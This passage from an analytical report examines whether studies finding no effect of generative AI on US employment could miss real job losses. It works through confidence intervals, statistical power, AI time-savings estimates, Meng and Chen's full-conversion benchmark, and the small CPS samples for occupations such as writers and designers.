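| Problems specific to graduates | As the affected classes leave university | Recent graduates, then older groups as they age | Little difference between jobs with similar education |
| Older decline in exposed occupations | Steady, with no change in 2022 | No particular age | No clear difference |
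| **What ADP's records show** | Decline since mid-2020, continuing past the old level after November 2022 | Large losses at 22–25, much smaller ones at 26–30 | Losses among the young with automating use only |

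## How large a loss the findings of no effect could miss

Most national comparisons of workers more and less exposed to AI found no clear effect on employment. Each estimate has a margin of error, so the comparisons could have missed a real loss within that margin.

### Finding no effect and ruling one out

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Calculating Approximate Standard Errors and Confidence Intervals for Current Population Survey Estimates* (2018) gives a useful example. Suppose the survey shows that the number of unemployed men rose by 150,000 in a month. A different sample of households would have given a somewhat different answer, and the standard error, the typical size of these chance differences, is about 126,000. The 90 percent confidence interval is

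150,000 ± 1.645 × 126,000,

or from a fall of 57,000 to a rise of 357,000. Because that range includes zero, statisticians call the change "not significant". But the best estimate is still a rise of 150,000, and the survey can't exclude one more than twice as large.

A null result is more informative when its confidence interval excludes all but small effects. Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out effects larger than 2 percent in Denmark. A study whose interval reached 20 percent could rule out only effects larger than that, though both could be reported as finding no effect.

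A study's power determines how large an effect must be before the study is likely to detect it. The usual standard is an 80 percent chance of detection, which requires a true effect about 2.8 times the standard error. *Execution and Evaluation* used the CPS to test whether beginners in the office and professional jobs most suited to AI became less likely to be employed after 2022. It found no effect, but the smallest effect it could reliably detect was about 0.8 percentage points. Unemployment in management and professional occupations averaged 2.5 percent in 2025, so beginners' unemployment could have risen noticeably without the study detecting it.

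### How much time AI saves

The time AI saves is one guide to how many jobs it could have replaced. Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate this in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, using a quarterly online survey of US workers aged 18 to 64. Respondents who used generative AI for their job in the past week report how many more hours they would have needed without it, and non-users are counted as saving nothing. On this measure, AI saved 1.4 percent of all work hours in late 2024 and 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

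Workers spent more time using AI than they saved. According to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the share of work hours in which people used AI rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent over roughly the same period. By workers' own estimates, an hour of work with AI therefore saves about 20 minutes.

In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen consider full conversion, in which employers cut jobs in proportion to the time AI saves. A firm whose 100 employees save 2.2 percent of their time would keep about 98 of them. Across roughly 160 million US jobs, a 2.2 percent cut would eliminate 3.5 million, many times Goldman Sachs' estimate of 192,000 a year.

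The loss would also be severe if it fell on one age group. In the exposed Danish occupations, workers aged 22 to 25 held about 8 percent of the jobs. If an American firm with the same age mix made the whole 2.2 percent cut among those workers, more than a quarter of their jobs would disappear.

The loss could be larger than full conversion implies. If a shop owner stops hiring a copywriter and uses ChatGPT herself, the copywriter loses the whole job, whether or not the owner reports saving time. Firms that stop hiring because of what they expect AI to do can also cut more work than AI currently saves.

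### What the national comparisons allow

Meng and Chen re-estimated two of the national comparisons, the Budget Lab's and Chandar's, with CPS data. They also ran their own analysis of 686 occupations in OEWS. The table shows how employment changed in more exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones, in log points, which are close to percentages for changes this small. The first two rows compare two groups of workers. The other rows give the difference associated with one standard deviation of exposure. The last column converts the full-conversion benchmark into the same units.

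| Comparison | Period | Estimate | 95 percent interval | Expected under full conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget Lab, re-estimated | Early 2022 to early 2026 | +1.3 | −5.0 to +7.6 | About −4.6 |
| Chandar, re-estimated | Late 2022 to early 2025 | +0.6 | −4.9 to +6.3 | About −4 |
| OEWS, within broad occupation groups | May 2022 to May 2025 | −0.7 | −2.2 to +0.8 | −1.2 to −1.4 |
| OEWS, across all occupations | May 2022 to May 2025 | −2.7 | −4.1 to −1.3 | −1.2 to −1.4 |
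| OEWS, across all occupations | May 2016 to May 2019 | −1.6 | −3.5 to +0.3 | – |

In the Budget Lab comparison, the more exposed group would have fallen about 4.6 percent behind if every saved hour had become a lost job. The estimate is a small gain, but its interval extends to a loss of 5.0 percent, so the data can't rule out a 4.6 percent loss.

Meng and Chen express the same result as a response per unit of AI time. The Budget Lab data are consistent with a response of up to 0.39. At 0.39, if people in an occupation use AI for 10 percent of their working time, employment there could be about 3.9 percent lower than it would otherwise be. Workers in that period saved about 0.36 hours for each hour they spent using AI, so full conversion of the saved time into lower employment would be a response of 0.36.

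The two numbers are so close that small changes in method can change the conclusion. In one version, which removes the trend from 2015 to 2019, an early calculation using 499 simulated samples ruled out full conversion. When Meng and Chen increased the number of samples to almost 2 million, the limit was 0.38 and full conversion could no longer be ruled out.

Unemployment rates can miss even larger losses because most people don't stay unemployed for long. Suppose an occupation with 10,000 workers loses 25 jobs a month for three years, or 9 percent in total. In Meng and Chen's calculation, a quarter of lost jobs put someone into unemployment, and 45 percent of unemployed people leave unemployment each month, either by finding work or by giving up looking. The number unemployed at any time would then rise by only

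25 × 0.25 / 0.45 ≈ 14,

which adds 0.14 percentage points to the unemployment rate. When they re-estimated Anthropic's comparison of exposed and unexposed workers, the 95 percent interval ran from a relative fall in unemployment of 0.15 points to a rise of 0.58. A 9 percent loss of jobs would be easy to overlook in those data.

### The assumptions behind 0.39

The calculation requires that an hour of AI use affect employment equally in every occupation, which seems unlikely for jobs as different as accounting and copywriting. It also requires that the people in the survey of AI use resemble those in the employment data, and that nothing else related to exposure affected employment.

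Workers must also not move between the groups, because a copywriter who becomes a home health aide would count twice in the measured gap.

The most doubtful assumption is probably that AI use is proportional to an occupation's exposure score. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that exposure scores explain between 5 and 53 percent of the variation in AI use across occupations, depending on the score. In four out of five occupations, more than 20 percent of workers use AI, so many people in the "unexposed" comparison group use it too.

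Meng and Chen found that, across 22 broad groups of occupations, hours of AI use rose with exposure only about a quarter as steeply as they would if use were proportional to exposure. If the same were true of individual occupations, full conversion would open a gap of only about 1 percent in the Budget Lab comparison, far too small to detect. They caution that results for broad groups can't establish what happens within them, and the estimate is imprecise.

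Meng and Chen also made several choices after they knew the relevant results, including which occupations had enough survey respondents to keep. They disclose this, but it is a reason to give little weight to the exact difference between 0.39 and 0.36.

### Why one version shows a loss

The OEWS analysis within broad groups compares graphic designers with other arts and media workers, for example, and accountants with other business and financial staff. An occupation one standard deviation more exposed to AI grew about 0.7 percent less over three years. That estimate (−0.0069) is smaller than its standard error (0.0076), which measures the typical chance error.

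Full conversion would have produced a coefficient between about −0.012 and −0.014, well within the confidence interval. For the interval around the same estimate to exclude a coefficient of that size, the standard error would have to be 51 to 64 percent smaller. Halving a standard error normally takes four times as much data, which here would mean about 2,700 detailed occupations, and there aren't that many to study.

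Without the broad groups, the coefficient is −0.027 and clearly different from zero. This version also compares office work with health care, construction and restaurants, so anything else that made office jobs grow more slowly than jobs in those industries will look like an effect of AI. For example, restaurants were still recovering from the pandemic in 2022, and health care has been growing for years.

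Meng and Chen repeated the analysis for 2016 to 2019, when generative AI couldn't have been the cause, to see whether exposed occupations were already falling behind. This placebo test gave −0.016, more than half of the later figure. The difference between the two is −0.011, with a margin of error of about 0.024 if the two estimates are independent, so the decline may have sped up after 2022 or continued as before. The placebo estimate isn't clearly different from zero either, so it doesn't firmly establish an older decline.

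Like controlling for education, comparing only within broad groups would remove any loss that AI spread evenly across office jobs. But the full −0.027 is about twice what full conversion predicts, so time savings alone are unlikely to explain it.

### How many writers and designers the survey reaches

According to Bick and colleagues, the CPS covered 158,472 employed people aged 18 to 64 over four months in 2025 and 2026, or about 39,600 a month. Each therefore represents roughly 4,000 workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages* lists 256,000 writers and authors, of whom 22,000 were unemployed. The survey would reach about 60 of the remaining 234,000 in a typical month.

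Because of repeat interviews, a year of data includes only a little over three times as many different people as a month, or about 200 working writers. The chance error in a count of 200 is about the square root of 200, which is 14, or 7 percent. When comparing two years, the errors in both counts matter, and together they come to about 10 percent:

7% × √2 ≈ 10%.

A fall would therefore have to be about 28 percent (2.8 × 10) to have an 80 percent chance of being detected. The table shows the same rough calculation for other occupations. The calculation leaves out complications such as the survey's weights, and including them would generally make the detectable falls larger.

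| Occupation | Working in 2025 | Respondents in a month | Fall the survey would probably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants and auditors | 1,766,000 | About 440 | 10% |
| Graphic designers | 285,000 | About 70 | 26% |
| Writers and authors | 234,000 | About 60 | 28% |
| Editors | 114,000 | About 30 | 40% |
| Web and digital interface designers | 69,000 | About 17 | About half |
| Technical writers | 55,000 | About 14 | More than half |

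Published respondent counts for a related occupation are just as small. Unionstats' *Union Membership, Coverage, Density and Employment by Occupation* uses the one-quarter of the CPS sample that answers questions about earnings each month. Its data for all of 2024 include only 35 advertising and promotions managers, who represented 42,000 employees.

According to Bick and colleagues, AI saved 2.7 percent of work hours in arts, design and media occupations in the second quarter of 2026, and no more than 3.5 percent in any earlier quarter. If employers had cut jobs in proportion to the time saved, the losses among writers or designers would have had little chance of showing up in the survey. Accountants are in a broad group that saved 3.2 percent of its hours in early 2026, and a job loss of that size would also be too small to detect reliably.

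Unemployment rates for these occupations are based on very few unemployed survey respondents. Writers' rate of 8.5 percent in 2025 was about twice the national rate of 4.3 percent, but it reflected only five or six unemployed writers at any time. The true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 5 to 12 percent. For web and digital interface designers, the rate reflected only one or two unemployed respondents. The 2025 averages also lack October, when a government shutdown stopped the survey, and Beech notes that the survey's response rate has declined over the past decade.

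A large enough change does show up in CPS data. In FRED's *Employed full time*, which uses those data, the number of full-time salaried writers fell from 152,000 in 2022 to 101,000 in 2023, the largest drop in a series that begins in 2000. Writers' losses look severe mainly in comparison with 2022, as they do in the employers' survey, although this drop looks like the effect of ChatGPT and is probably too large to be only sampling error. The number had been 98,000 in 2020, and it recovered to 113,000 in 2024, higher than in any year before 2021. It had also changed sharply before ChatGPT, jumping from 79,000 to 103,000 and back between 2013 and 2015.

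Full-time employees are also fewer than half of all working writers, and many of the rest are self-employed.

Changes to job categories make it harder to check for earlier trends. Unionstats' *Union Membership, Coverage, Density, and Employment by Occupation, 1983-2024* shows that the CPS adopted new occupation codes in 2011 and again in 2020. For an occupation whose definition changed in 2020, researchers have less than three years of consistent data before ChatGPT's release, and the pandemic disrupted much of that period.

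### Data older than the current models

The re-estimated Budget Lab comparison ends in early 2026, and the OEWS analysis ends in May 2025. AI companies have since released their strongest models, so these null results don't measure how those models affect employment.

The OEWS data reflect even less AI use, because the May 2025 estimates include responses from as far back as November 2022. Meng and Chen put AI's share of work hours at zero in the first two of the six survey rounds and at 3.0, 3.2, 4.1 and 4.9 percent in the other four. The average across the six rounds is about 2.5 percent, less than half the spring 2026 level.

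If AI use keeps growing, the same comparisons will become more informative. If the time saved doubled, full conversion would produce a gap of about 9 percent in the Budget Lab comparison, and another estimate near zero with today's margin of error would rule out a gap that large. Meng and Chen recommend that surveys report AI hours by occupation, but this would help for writers and designers only if the surveys also reached many more of them.
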